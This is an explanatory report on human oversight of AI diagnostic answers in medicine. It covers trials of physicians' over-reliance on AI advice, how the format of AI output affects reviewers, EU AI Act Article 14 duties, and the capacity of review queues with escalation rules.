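Having a doctor review an AI's answer doesn't always make it more accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In the other two, AI assistance helped physicians, but physicians using AI weren't reliably better than the AI alone.

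In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

Physicians who were wrong adopted the AI's right answer 64.3% of the time, and those who were right kept their answer against wrong AI advice 64.6% of the time. Both rates depended on whether the physician thought at least one cited source supported the AI.

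| | Source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

A citation that looks right is probably one of the easiest ways to mislead a careful reviewer, though the second row covers only 48 decisions and the study didn't assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random. Physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

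Experience and training reduce over-reliance but don't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have encouraged misplaced trust.

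The trial in the first section, in which wrong suggestions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 14 points, involved 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of them did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Much lower figures can be misleading if the AI was rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that AI assistance made pathologists less accurate in only 0.6% of 5,264 observations, and that they adopted a harmful AI error in 12 (0.2%). But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so about one in ten of its errors did harm. The harm rate per AI error matters more for escalation, because a committee's answers are wrong more often in the cases it escalates. If 40% of those answers are wrong, and one in ten of the wrong answers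 misleads the reviewer, the committee would add errors in 4% of escalated cases.

A check can also make decisions look better without measurably helping patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, an AI checked clinicians' work. ReachMD, a medical education site, reports better documentation and treatment planning, but treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it. Failures were rare, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

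### What to hand the reviewer

A committee can give the reviewer its answer, a list of candidates, its reasoning or only the evidence. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared the first three in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without help, with only an answer from GPT-4, with its five most likely diagnoses, or with its step-by-step reasoning.

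| What the radiologist saw | Accuracy compared with no help | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | +5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked candidates | +2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Part of that gain came from GPT-4 being right more often: it was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a bare answer, and 65% when it gave a list and only the top answer counted. On cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format, radiologists did about as well with the list (95.8%) as with the reasoning (94.0%).

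The list's poor result suggests that the candidate sets in the previous section could also perform poorly. Those sets come with a statistical guarantee that GPT-4's lists lacked, but reviewers may still settle on the first option. Showing the candidates in random order might help, though Spitzer and colleagues didn't test this.

*Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) describes a multi-agent system from Google that interviews patients and drafts a diagnosis, a treatment plan and a message for a physician to approve. In 60 simulated cases, physicians preferred overseeing the AI to overseeing human clinicians who followed the same procedure. But the AI's notes were wordier, so they took longer to review, and the physicians found oversight mentally demanding.

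A sensible procedure is to show the reviewer the original case first and record an independent answer. The committee can then show its candidates, the strongest evidence for and against each, and the exact passages it relied on. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, and they still changed some right answers to wrong ones. But recording the first answer shows when a reviewer has switched to the AI's view, so the committee can send those cases to a second person. In that study, at least 133 of the 736 decisions (18%) would have needed a second reading.

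### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must also verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. This two-person rule has some exceptions and doesn't cover medicine.

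These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, as the physicians with 20 hours of AI training showed. A second reviewer could help more. If each reviewer independently switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 35% of the time, both do so only about 12% of the time. But reviewers who see the same persuasive citation will often make the same mistake, so the second reviewer should answer without seeing the AI's advice.

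### When the queue is full

Suppose a committee handles 1,000 cases a day and escalates 30% of them to human reviewers, who spend ten minutes on each. That is 300 × 10 = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, of reviewing a day. If each reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, the service needs nine reviewers. Second readings for 18% of the escalated cases would add nine hours a day.

With only 40 hours available, reviewers finish 240 cases a day and leave 60 unreviewed. After five days, 300 cases are waiting, more than a full day's work. Waits can grow long even before demand exceeds capacity, because cases arrive unevenly. In a standard queueing model with one reviewer and ten-minute reviews, the average wait is 40 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and over three hours at 95%.

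Time pressure can make reviewers' mistakes worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists who used AI advice to estimate the share of tumour cells in a sample. They abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's incorrect one in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, but their errors were larger under pressure.

Quietly lowering the standard for acting is no better. With Jung and colleagues' judges, reducing the required agreement from 85% to 80% would cut the human work on 1,000 cases from 65 hours to 37, but would also allow more errors. Whoever is responsible for the service should make that choice openly rather than leave it to software that lowers the threshold whenever the queue grows.

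When there isn't time to review everything, reviewers should start with the cases where they can prevent the most harm. If all reviews take equally long, the benefit of each is (1 − p)L − hL. With h = 0.02, reviewing a case with p = 0.90 and L = 100 has a benefit of 8. Reviewing a case with p = 0.70 and L = 20 has a benefit of 5.6, so the second case should wait, even though the committee is less sure of the answer.

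Delay can do harm, and the committee should include that harm in the loss from escalating. In a case with p = 0.85 and L = 100, acting has an expected loss of 15, and escalating has a loss of 7 if a reviewer is free. If each hour of waiting adds 3, escalating becomes the worse choice after about two hours and 40 minutes. With a four-hour queue, the total loss from escalating is 19.

A third option is often to take a cautious, reversible step while the case waits, such as keeping the patient under observation. If this step adds a loss of 4 and prevents the harm that waiting would cause, the total loss is 11, lower than for acting immediately or for waiting without the step. Developers should agree on such steps with clinicians in advance, for each kind of urgent case, so that a full queue never leaves a patient waiting without care.
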